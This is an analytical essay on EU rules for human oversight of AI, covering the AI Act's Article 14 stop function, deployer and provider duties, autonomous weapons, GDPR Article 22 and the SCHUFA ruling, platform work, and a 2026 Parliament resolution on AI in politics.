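The 2021 resolution defines an AI system as software, or a device containing it, that shows behaviour resembling intelligence, for example by processing data, interpreting its environment and acting with some autonomy towards a goal. A modern spam filter plausibly meets this definition because it learns from past messages, classifies new ones and hides some of them without human approval. It can also behave in unforeseen ways, for instance by hiding a job offer because the employer's address resembles that of a known fraudster.

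Paragraph 3 requires that a human have the means to intervene "at all times", but it doesn't require anyone to watch the filter continuously. Requiring that would be absurd, because an email company would need an enormous staff to follow millions of messages, and those people would be reading other people's email.

On that reading, most spam filters already come close to meeting the requirement. The user can retrieve the job offer from the spam folder, correct the filter by marking the sender as safe, or turn filtering off. The company can withdraw a faulty update for everyone. Turning the filter off lets through messages designed to steal passwords, so the 2020 idea of returning to a safe earlier version suits spam filters better than a plain off switch.

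It is difficult to decide who has to be available. A large email company has engineers on duty overnight, but a sports club that runs its own mail server has only one volunteer, who is asleep then. If the club complies because the volunteer could in principle get up and log in, "at all times" requires very little. If the club has to find someone for the night shift, the cost far exceeds the value of the few messages that might otherwise be lost.

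The last event on the list causes more trouble. Spammers would like a copy of the filter so that they can test their messages against it before sending them. If they got hold of it, paragraph 3 would require that a person still be able to correct, halt or disable it. The company can do this if the filter runs only on its own servers, but generally can't if the spammers have copied the program to their own computers. The company could build in a remote switch, but the spammers might remove it, and honest customers would depend on a product that the company, or a hacker who found the switch, could turn off remotely.

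For a spam filter, then, either users already have the general power or nobody can guarantee it. Writing it into law would mostly add the cost of proving compliance, which supports Halicki and Séjourné's case for confining the duty to high-risk technologies. But their solution relies on officials to foresee which systems could do serious harm, and the purpose of a stop function is to deal with harm that people failed to foresee. Officials would have no reason to list a filter that hides advertisements as high-risk, for example, but the same filter could hide test results if a hospital started receiving them by email.

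## The position that control should match risk: the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the maker of a spam filter does not have to provide for human oversight. The Commission and the Council wanted to limit that duty to systems that can seriously harm people. They reasoned that oversight costs money for every system, while its benefit depends on what the system can do. If the duty covered an app that sorts holiday photos, its maker would have to design controls for an overseer, write instructions and keep records for inspectors, and this would prevent only a few misfiled pictures. The same effort spent on hiring software could prevent qualified people from missing out on a job because of a fault. When the ministers adopted their position in December 2022, the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) called it "a delicate balance" that would boost innovation and the uptake of AI.

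The Act adjusts control to risk in two steps. It first sorts systems by use. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A tool that only converts CVs into a standard format can be exempt from the high-risk rules because it performs a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Article 14 then adjusts the oversight of high-risk systems to "the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Software that suggests ten candidates to a recruiter therefore needs less oversight than software that sends rejection letters itself.

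The Commission's 2021 draft of Article 14 did not contain that phrase. The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 had similar wording, under which oversight should take into account the specific risks, the level of automation and the context. The Parliament was thus helping to write a rule that matches human control to risk, two and a half years after it had demanded such control over all AI. It adopted the text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

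### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A recruiter who sees only a score of 41 next to a name can't do much with it. She can do more if the screen also shows that the software deducted 30 points for a two-year gap in employment. The duty falls on the provider because an employer can rarely add such a screen to a finished product.

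Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This covers the system's intended use and any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee, such as an employer ranking nurses with software it bought to rank warehouse staff. Oversight matters most for the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Those requirements apply separately, so a provider can't rely on human oversight to make up for poor training data.

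Under paragraph 3, the provider builds some measures into the system, where this is technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. For example, the software could include a chart of how many men and women it shortlists each month, and the provider could instruct the deployer to have a recruiter read every tenth rejected application. The provider chooses both kinds of measure, although it may not know the workplace where they will be used.

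Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and deal with anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
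- (e) intervene in its operation or halt it with a stop function.

Point (a) became weaker before adoption. The Commission's draft required overseers to "fully understand" the system, but nobody fully understands a large neural network, not even the people who trained it. The Parliament changed "fully" to "sufficiently", and the final text uses "properly". The draft also required overseers to be able to deal with anomalies "as soon as possible", but the final version of point (a) omits that phrase and doesn't mention speed.

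Point (b) is an odd item in a list of abilities because a provider can't give a recruiter a lasting awareness of her own habits the way it can give her a button. The provider can warn her, train her, or design the screen so that she must record her own opinion before seeing the software's output. The Act doesn't specify which of these is enough.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The rule does not apply to a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller matches her own passport. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2022), written under the French Presidency, added the word "separately", and the Parliament's 2023 text added the requirement of competence,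 training and authority.

The word "separately" matters because independent checks let fewer false matches through. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only about one false match in 25. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and goes along with it, the rate stays at one in five. Even reviewers who work separately will confirm more than one in 25, because a face that fools one of them is likely to fool the other.

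Member states or the EU can legislate to waive this check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), the Presidency defended this and other exceptions, arguing that the police had to be able to keep using AI in their work. That argument is reasonable when officers have seconds to identify an armed suspect at a station. But the exception isn't confined to emergencies. It also covers the authorities whose mistakes harm people most, since the police may arrest someone on a false match, while a shop might turn a customer away.

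### "As appropriate and proportionate"

The provider must enable the five abilities in paragraph 4 only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the stop function is not an absolute requirement, even for high-risk systems.

The Commission's draft had only "as appropriate to the circumstances". In January 2022 the French Presidency added "and proportionate", saying it wanted to make clear that the technical requirements fall on the provider and to keep them from being "too excessive". A measure is inappropriate if it doesn't suit the system. For example, software that marks one batch of exam papers every June has little use for an emergency stop, because the school can hold back the results. A measure that suits the system can still be disproportionate if it is too burdensome for the harm it prevents.

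That second test gives providers more discretion. The provider of hiring software might argue that a chart of shortlisting rates would be useful but too expensive for a small company to build. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, so the provider makes this judgement first. An authority may disagree later, after the software has been ranking people for a year. But a list without a qualifier would have required the same five abilities for a surgical robot and an exam marker, which the risk-based approach was meant to avoid.

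### How the stop function changed

The Commission's draft did not include the words about a safe state. It required only that a person be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The Presidency's text of January 2022 did not change this clause.

The Parliament had already asked in 2020 for halts that restore safe functionality. Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish EPP member, now proposed that overseers should also be able to put a system into a fail-safe mode or under manual control, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Jörgen WARBORN related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Simply cutting the power would be the wrong way to stop a factory robot holding a pane of glass above a worker, for example. Warborn proposed this even though he opposed heavy regulation; he warned in another amendment that overregulation would divert money from research to "unnecessary compliance costs".

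The Parliament's 2023 text requires the stop procedure to let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". It makes an exception where human interference would increase the risks or worsen the system's performance, judged by the state of the art. The final Act keeps the safe-state requirement but drops the exception.

| Text | What the stop function must do | Exception | Qualifier for all five abilities |
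|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Interrupt the system | None | "as appropriate to the circumstances" |
| Council Presidency, January 2022 | Interrupt the system | None | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Bring it to a halt in a safe state | If intervening raises risks or worsens performance | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" |
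| Final Act, 2024 | Bring it to a halt in a safe state | None | "as appropriate and proportionate" |

The part of the Parliament's exception about risk was sensible. A surgeon should not be able to accidentally stop a machine that is keeping a patient's blood circulating during an operation. The part about performance would have gone much further. If software detected tumours better than most radiologists, human interference would worsen its performance on average, so its provider could have argued that it needed no stop function. Providers of the systems with the best test results would have had the strongest argument for omitting one, yet users might still need to stop such a system when a miscalibrated scanner makes it wrong about every patient.

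Although the exception was dropped, providers still have options for the blood pump. They can design the stop so that a second pump takes over, which would be the safe state in that case. Point (e) also lets a person "intervene" instead of interrupting, for example by changing the flow rate. If no form of halt would be safe, a provider can still argue that a stop function is not "appropriate", but it has to make this case for a particular machine, without a clause creating a presumption in its favour. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no change to Article 14 by the AI Omnibus.

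### Article 4a, the principle for all AI

The Parliament still wanted a rule that covered every AI system, including spam filters and photo apps. Its 2023 text included a new Article 4a, which would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles. The first was human agency and oversight, meaning that AI should serve people, respect their dignity and autonomy, and work in a way that people can appropriately control and oversee.

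The article would have demanded little of them. For high-risk systems, meeting the Act's detailed requirements counted as following the principles. For other systems, companies could follow the principles through transparency rules, technical standards or codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations". An email company that let users retrieve messages from the spam folder would probably have done enough. If it hadn't, it is unclear what an inspector could have ordered it to do.

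On 24 November 2023, less than two weeks before the last scheduled trilogue, the Presidency's negotiating table still listed Article 4a as unsettled. The final Act omits the article, but recital 27 keeps its definition of human agency and oversight almost word for word, as part of a non-binding summary of the 2019 guidelines. Article 95 encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct that apply some of the high-risk requirements to other systems.

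The outcome was therefore of little concern to companies outside the high-risk class. The larger loss may have been a less noticed paragraph of Article 4a, which required the European standards bodies to treat the principles as "outcome-based objectives" when writing standards for high-risk systems. They would have had to address whether people actually control a system, as well as whether it has the right control features.

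### A hiring system that starts rejecting women

Article 14 gives people the ability to stop a system but does not oblige them to use it. Other articles impose that obligation and divide it between the deployer, the provider and the authorities. For hiring software, these articles apply only from 2 December 2027, the postponed date reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Suppose a hotel chain receives 200 applications a month from women and 200 from men, and its software shortlists about 30% of each. Then the provider installs an update, and the share of women shortlisted falls to 12%.

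A single recruiter is unlikely to notice the drop. If she handles ten women's applications in a week, she would normally see about three on the shortlist, and now she sees one. But she would see one or none about one week in seven even if nothing had changed. Over a month, the chain should have about 60 women on its shortlists and has 24, which chance can't plausibly explain. Someone has to look at the totals to see this, so detection depends on whether the provider built the chart, or told the chain to do its own count, under Article 14(3). If the update had harmed an ethnic minority instead, the chain might not hold the data needed to see the pattern.

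Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. The Council's position, Council of the EU (2022), already included competence, training and authority. Authority matters most here. A junior recruiter who spots the gap but needs a regional director's permission to turn off the software lacks that authority.

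Once someone notices that the system is leaving women off the shortlist, the overseer can put individual women back on it, but only halting the system protects the others. If the system were halted in a safe state, their applications would wait for a person to read them.

Article 26(5) then requires a deployer to suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system, used according to its instructions, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. The German technology association VDE includes suspension in its list of the deployer's oversight tasks. "Reason to consider" and "may" set a low threshold, which is right because the chain can't yet know whether the update is to blame. A new job advertisement may have attracted women with less experience, for example, but the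 chain has to suspend the software before it finds out.

The Council's 2022 version also required deployers to interrupt use when they identified a serious incident. The final Act's sentence on serious incidents requires them only to report it. The change probably makes little difference to the hotel chain, since discrimination against applicants is a risk to fundamental rights and triggers the duty to suspend use anyway. It might matter after a one-off accident that seems unlikely to recur.

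Under Article 20, if the provider has reason to consider that the software breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawing the software keeps it from reaching new customers, but the hotel chain already has it. A recall covers existing customers, and by definition includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. The Commission's draft did not list disabling as a separate option; the Parliament's 2023 text added it. For software that runs on the provider's own servers, disabling is the quickest remedy, because the provider can switch off the update for every employer at once, including those that never checked their figures. Restoring the previous version may be better still, provided that it treated women fairly.

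Under Article 79, the national market surveillance authority can act even if the provider denies that anything is wrong. When it has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act, and it must involve the bodies that protect fundamental rights if those rights are at stake. If it finds a breach, it must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the system faces a ban or restriction on the national market. The authority then informs the Commission and the other member states, so that the system does not stay in use elsewhere in the EU.

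Fifteen working days is short for an official procedure, but in those three weeks the software would keep about 25 more women off the hotel chain's shortlists. The period also begins only after an evaluation that may take months. Only the deployer's duty to suspend use of the software therefore protects applicants in time. However, the deployer bought the software to save work and would have to read 400 applications a month without it.

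Articles 20, 26 and 79 don't require the hotel chain to reopen the files of the women it has already rejected. Those applicants would have to rely on equality law, and most don't know they have anything to complain about.

The authorities' powers are also weaker outside the high-risk class. Under Article 82, an authority can act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement and still endangers people. Under Article 79, it can examine any other AI system, but it can order a correction to such a system only if the system breaks a rule in the Act. Hardly any of those rules apply to a spam filter, even one that hides hospital test results. Other laws on product safety may fill this gap.

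### The Spanish guideline and the draft European standard

Phrases such as "as appropriate and proportionate" leave it unclear what a provider should build. Two documents offer more detailed answers, but these answers differ.

The non-binding guideline by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, is based on a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. It recommends that every high-risk system, whatever its degree of autonomy, have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan so that the work can go on without it. For example, an office that grants social aid would need to be able to turn off its software and still keep paying families.

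For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop, even when there are many actions to validate. It does not particularly recommend letting the system act first and having a person reverse mistakes later, because damage to someone's rights may be difficult to undo. This advice is stricter than Article 14, which does not require a person to approve each output.

The advice works for the aid office because an official can check each family's file before setting the amount. AESIA's other example is an insulin pump, where a doctor must validate or adjust each proposed dose before the patient receives it. That is feasible if the dose changes only occasionally, but many modern pumps adjust the flow every few minutes, and no doctor could approve each change. Requiring approval would mean giving up the automatic adjustments that keep the patient safe while asleep.

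The guideline's most useful idea is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces wrong outputs, so that the deployer can test whether its staff catch them. For example, the software might propose a dose that doesn't fit the patient's blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA restricts this mode to test environments, because in real use someone could act on a planted error. It also wants the system to record what it proposed and what the person finally did, which would let the aid office see how often its officials disagree with the software.

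The guideline divides these tasks much as Article 14(3) does. The deployer chooses how much autonomy to allow and writes the accompanying procedure, while the provider supplies the technical means, including a manual on how to interrupt the system. Training should end with an assessment of whether people have learned the material.

The European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The standard is one of several running late. Companies don't have to follow a standard, but once the EU has formally endorsed it, those that do can presume that they meet the corresponding parts of the Act. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations in any sector that put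 AI systems on the market or into service.

The contents list published by DIN sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. At the hotel chain, someone could review the month's figures, the software could raise an alert when the rates for men and women diverge, or a person could follow every ranking as it happens. Continuous monitoring would cost the most and, as the recruiter's ten applications show, might reveal the least. This scheme is more flexible than AESIA's preference for approving every action.

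The draft also covers the time available to react and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which might include the insulin pump. It addresses the overloading of overseers, limits on the risk that may remain when a provider leaves measures to the deployer, and testing for automation bias. It sets separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving to a safe state. For remote biometric identification, it covers technical means of preventing the use of unreviewed matches and ways to keep reviewers independent of each other.

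### Abilities without a pass mark

A system can satisfy all five points of Article 14(4) even if its overseer catches almost no problems, like a loan officer who approves everything without reading it. The Act requires that people "can" oversee the system effectively, but it sets no measure of whether they do.

For the software itself, by contrast, Article 15 requires the provider to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions. An employer can therefore look up how often the software makes mistakes, but not how many of those mistakes a typical recruiter will catch. Both rates determine how many applicants are wrongly rejected. If the software wrongly rejects 4% of 5,000 applicants, it makes 200 mistakes. A recruiter who catches 60% of them leaves 80 people wrongly rejected, while one who catches 10% leaves 180.

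Defenders of the Act can reasonably point to two of its provisions. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, so an authority could find that a stop button is not enough if nobody ever has reason to press it. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, to make sure that they meet the Act's requirements, including human oversight. On this reading, the law already requires a test of oversight and lets the provider decide what it contains. A single pass mark for all systems would make little sense, because a rate of catching errors that is acceptable for shortlisting waiters could be disastrous for insulin doses.

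These replies show that the Act permits a test of effectiveness, but not that anyone will run a demanding one. The provider chooses the metric and has an incentive to choose one it can pass, such as whether overseers have completed their training. It also tests in its own offices, perhaps with its own attentive staff, while oversight in practice depends on a hotel recruiter who has a queue of applications and a manager who wants the posts filled by Friday. Article 26 makes the hotel responsible for her competence and support, but doesn't require it to measure how well she oversees the system.

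*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) points to the European and international standards then in preparation for guidance on such tests. AESIA's forced errors would be a practical method. If a recruiter catches 30 of 50 planted mistakes, her catch rate is 60%, though with so few trials the true rate could be from about 46% to 74%. Someone would still have to decide whether 60% is enough, and the Act does not make anyone responsible for deciding this before the software goes into use.

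Errors planted in a test environment also measure how people behave when they know they are being tested. Airports deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures screeners see during an ordinary shift, and telling them straight afterwards. A hotel chain could do the same by adding an invented, highly qualified applicant to the rejected pile, where a missed error would harm nobody.

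## The position that some decisions must stay with people

Article 14 lets a high-risk system operate as long as a person can step in. Many members of the European Parliament think this is not enough for some decisions. They want a person to make those decisions, or the EU to ban the use of AI for them. Suppose a court let software set sentences that a judge could change. On this view, the arrangement would be wrong even if the judge caught every mistake, because no person would have decided the sentences she left unchanged.

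### Weapons without meaningful human control

The European Parliament first called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2014, in a resolution on armed drones. Six political groups, from the EPP to the radical left, tabled its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which passed on 12 September 2018 by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. The resolution defines lethal autonomous weapons as those "without meaningful human control over the critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets.

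Members asked the EU governments to agree on a common position that ensures such control, "including during deployment" (quoted in Conn, 2018, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*). They also asked for international talks on a binding treaty to prohibit the weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots urged governments to act on this demand in *Heed the European Parliament's Call*. Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, told the Parliament that autonomous weapons must remain under human control and planned to raise the matter with defence ministers, according to the EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*.

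The case for the ban is partly moral. Bodil Valero, the Greens' security spokesperson, who had started the initiative, said the power over life and death "should never be taken out of human hands" (EU Reporter, *European Parliament to call for a ban on #KillerRobots*, 2018). The resolution adds a legal reason. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software may recognise a lorry, but members thought it could not judge whether destroying the lorry was worth the risk to a family in the next house.

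The ban was narrower than the slogan "killer robots" suggests, because members excluded weapons built to defend ships, troops or civilians against incoming missiles, shells and aircraft. They still wanted a person to decide on any attack on an aircraft with people aboard. The reason for the exclusion is that crews have little time to respond. If radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away and it flies at 300 metres a second, the crew has 50 seconds, and considerably less for each missile if several arrive together.

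### "Last resort" in 2021

Under a clause of the European Parliament's January 2021 resolution, which members narrowly approved in a split vote, autonomous weapons are lawful only as a last resort and under strict human control, with a person able to take over command at any time. Yet members also called for an EU strategy against these weapons and a ban on killer robots, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament adopts report on civil and military uses of AI*.

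Some of the contradiction comes from definitions. In 2018 a weapon counted as a lethal autonomous weapon only if it lacked meaningful human control, so no lethal autonomous weapon could be under strict human control. The 2021 clause makes sense only if the term also covers weapons that can choose their own targets under a person's supervision.

There is still disagreement about what the supervisor has to do. Suppose a drone circles above a road and fires at whatever it identifies as an enemy tank, while an operator watches and can take over. She has the power that the 2021 clause requires, but the drone will fire unless she intervenes. Elsewhere in the same resolution, members insisted that a person must always decide to select a target and use lethal force, which would require the drone to wait for her decision.

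Supporters of the conditional wording can argue that a ban would bind only the countries that accept it. Their soldiers would then face weapons they were not allowed to have, whereas a rule on how to use such weapons might attract more governments. This is a serious argument, but the two conditions are weak. An army losing a battle will easily conclude that it has reached its last resort. The other condition, that a person can take over command, fails when the enemy jams the radio link between drone and operator, and such jamming is part of the reason armies want autonomous drones.

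Several EU governments, including those of France and Germany, have proposed a two-tier approach in UN talks. It would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate the rest. This accommodates most of both resolutions, but the dispute then becomes which tier the drone above the road belongs in.

### The military exemption and the defence fund

The AI Act doesn't help answer that question, because Article 2(3) exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The Commission's draft exempted only military uses, and the Council added defence and national security. According to Recital 24, the exemption is justified because national security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, and because public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in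 the use of lethal force.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Act does not apply to software for tracking people from the air if the company sells it only to armies. If the company also sells it to mountain rescue teams, the civilian use has to comply. It is still odd that EU law can require a stop function in software that ranks restaurant staff but not in a drone that attacks people. The laws of war apply to the drone, and many states must check whether new weapons comply with them, but they contain nothing like Article 14's list of what an overseer must be able to do.

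The EU has more influence over what it pays for. In 2018 the Greens demanded that the European Defence Fund, which supports joint military research and development, not finance autonomous weapons (Greens/EFA, *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots*, 2018). The 2021 regulation that set up the fund meets much of this demand by barring funding for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over choosing and engaging targets in strikes against humans.

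The exclusion has gaps. It requires only the "possibility" of control, so a drone with a manual mode that nobody uses might qualify for funding. It covers only strikes against humans, which leaves room for a system that destroys unmanned vehicles by itself, even though the same targeting software could probably be trained to recognise people. The regulation also expressly allows funding for early warning and for defences against such weapons. The exclusion does not restrict what governments develop with their own money.

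Only an international agreement could close that last gap. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN arms talks in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. The talks work by consensus, so any single country could block the binding ban that the Parliament requested in September 2018. Both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

### Policing and the courts

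Under the January 2021 resolution, AI may assist decisions in civil life, too, but not make them. Wahl reports that this applied especially to areas run by the state, such as justice. Janes' *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI* quotes the view that AI can replace neither "human decision-making nor human contact". People may value a doctor's visit or an interview with a social worker apart from the decision it produces.

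The Parliament went further in a resolution of 6 October 2021 on AI in criminal law. The Bulgarian Socialist Petar Vitanov drafted the resolution, which passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. According to ActuIA, members opposed automatic recognition of people in public spaces and at borders, private databases for face recognition, policing based on predicted behaviour, and the rating of citizens. They also wanted a person to take every police or court decision with legal effects, so that someone would be accountable for it.

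They wanted a stricter rule for judges, a ban on AI that even proposes a decision. If software suggests 14 months in prison, the judge must find a reason to depart from it, and she may feel she needs a better reason to impose 8 months than 14. Without a suggestion, she would have to find reasons for whatever sentence she chose.

The AI Act doesn't ban AI from proposing court decisions. It classes software as high-risk if it helps courts research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Recital 61 says that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. A program that proposes a sentence is therefore lawful if it meets the requirements for high-risk systems.

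Article 5, which lists the banned uses, is closer to what the Parliament wanted, although each ban is narrower than the demand behind it.

| Use | What the Parliament wanted | What Article 5 bans |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting crime | No behavioural predictions about individuals or groups from past data | Predicting that a person will offend, if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Recognising people in public | No automatic recognition in public spaces | Live biometric identification by the police, with exceptions |
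| Rating citizens | No large-scale scoring of people | Social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to treatment in an unrelated context |
| Face databases | No police use of private ones | Building them by untargeted collection of images from the internet or CCTV |

The ban on predicting crime fits the view that people must decide. The police may not use software to identify likely burglars on the basis of age, address and debts. They may use it to support an officer's assessment of a suspect if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, such as a fingerprint at the scene.

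Social scoring is different because a human decision would not make it acceptable. If a town refused someone a nursery place because of unpaid parking fines, the refusal would be just as unfair whether an official or a computer made it. The demand for this ban is older than the Act. According to the European Parliament, the committee behind the January 2021 resolution had already called for a ban on scoring by public authorities. The AI Omnibus added the newest ban, on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. This ban has even less to do with who decides, because a person orders every picture. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, even the Greens and The Left, who opposed reopening the Act, welcomed the change.

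### Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* ruling

A much older rule covers decisions in general. In 1978, France banned court decisions based on automated profiles of a person's behaviour, and the EU adopted a wider rule in 1995. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, replaced the 1995 rule. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan meets this threshold, but showing them a badly chosen advertisement usually doesn't.

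Article 22 makes exceptions if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law allows it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Article 22 therefore often gives people a right to a second, human decision instead of a human decision from the start. Someone who doesn't know about this right, or doesn't have the energy to use it, gets only the automated decision.

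Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities make it harder for a company to avoid the article by having an employee click on each result. The employee's involvement can't be a token gesture. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice decided a harder case on 7 December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a debt. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score, but it gave only a general explanation and withheld the rest as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

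SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated credit scores automatically but argued that the bank made the decision. The bank, perhaps deciding through an employee, could not explain the score. On SCHUFA's reading, Article 22 of the GDPR would have protected almost nobody. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA then needs one of the three exceptions to Article 22's prohibition, and it must give applicants meaningful information about the logic of the score.

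The ruling's test is how a decision is made, not who signs it. Its weakness is that someone has to prove how heavily the bank relied on the score. If the bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who score below 90, that is strong evidence of heavy reliance. If it refuses 70, and its officers say they also considered income and rent, a court would find it much harder to decide, and the rejected applicant has no access to the bank's figures.

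In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 in the data omnibus, a companion to the AI Omnibus. The proposed text turns the right into a list of conditions under which a company may decide automatically. The three conditions stay much the same, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Under the older, stricter reading, a bank with enough staff to review applications might have struggled to show that automation was "necessary". The change would give companies more certainty, but it would also weaken the idea that a human decision is the normal case and automation needs a special reason.

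### Dismissals and suspended accounts

Work is the area where EU law comes closest to reserving a decision for people. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through an app, such as couriers and drivers, and gives member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under Article 10, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that causes equivalent harm. This applies even if the worker consents to an automated decision, which is sensible because a courier who refused to consent would probably not get the job.

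If a delivery app records that a courier stood still for 25 minutes while carrying a hot meal, the software may report this, but a person has to decide whether to suspend him. The platform must give him written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and he can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If he had stopped to help after an accident, the reviewer can lift the suspension. The platform must also give the people who oversee its systems the authority to override them, and it may not dismiss those people for doing so. Article 14 of the AI Act contains no equivalent protection against dismissal.

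Platforms can still automate other decisions, such as which courier gets an order and how much it pays, as long as they explain how the system works and evaluate its effects at least every two years. An app could leave a courier with almost no income by giving him fewer and fewer orders while his account stayed active. He would have to show that this was as harmful as a suspension.

The directive also doesn't cover a warehouse worker whose employer uses similar software. In December 2025 the Parliament asked for rules on algorithmic management for workers generally, following a report by Andrzej Buła, a Polish EPP member. Members wanted people to decide on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal and pay. The Commission replied on 10 March 2026, within its deadline, but was vague about its intentions, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*.

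### Political decisions

On 12 November 2026 the Parliament applied the same view to politics. It adopted a resolution on the institutional aspects of AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Members accepted that AI can help with evidence for policies and with simplifying and evaluating EU law, but said it must never replace human political responsibility or lead to "purely automated political decisions", in the words of EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026). The resolution is not binding, according to Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026).

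Members added that passage during the Parliament's work on the text. In his March 2026 draft, the rapporteur, Greek EPP member Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, asked only that AI in the EU institutions remain human-centred (European Parliament). He mainly wanted to give the Parliament more expertise. He proposed an AI observatory that would advise all committees, have no power to regulate and need no additional budget. He also wanted a global treaty on AI, with nuclear technology as the precedent, and a reform of European electoral law to make elections harder to manipulate.

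All of this survived in some form in the adopted resolution, which takes nuclear non-proliferation as the model for an international agreement. The resolution also contains demands that were not in the draft, such as new rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to algorithmic transparency and to the protection of a person's identity and likeness. Members want the EU institutions to prioritise European AI tools. After the vote, Kefalogiannis listed technological sovereignty first among his priorities, as Μουζακίτη reported in *Το ευρωπαϊκό στοίχημα για την AI* (2026). Gheorghe Piperea, who drafted the internal market committee's opinion, agreed that AI brings new risks to democracy but warned against a heavy or centralised European framework, according to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

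Taken literally, the ban on purely automated political decisions rules out almost nothing that happens today. Members of the Parliament have to vote in person, and no EU institution lets software adopt a law. Cases are harder when a politician formally makes the decision but has left most of the thinking to AI. Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, reports that a week before the vote, the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told members that they remain personally responsible for every legislative decision, though AI can help draft amendments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, reports that the Parliament was preparing new rules on the use of AI at the time.

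Such use may be hard for outsiders to see. In September, Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) reported on a study of the practice. Under Metsola's rule, a member who pastes in an AI-written amendment is responsible for it, but voters can't judge how she used that responsibility if they don't know that AI wrote the amendment.

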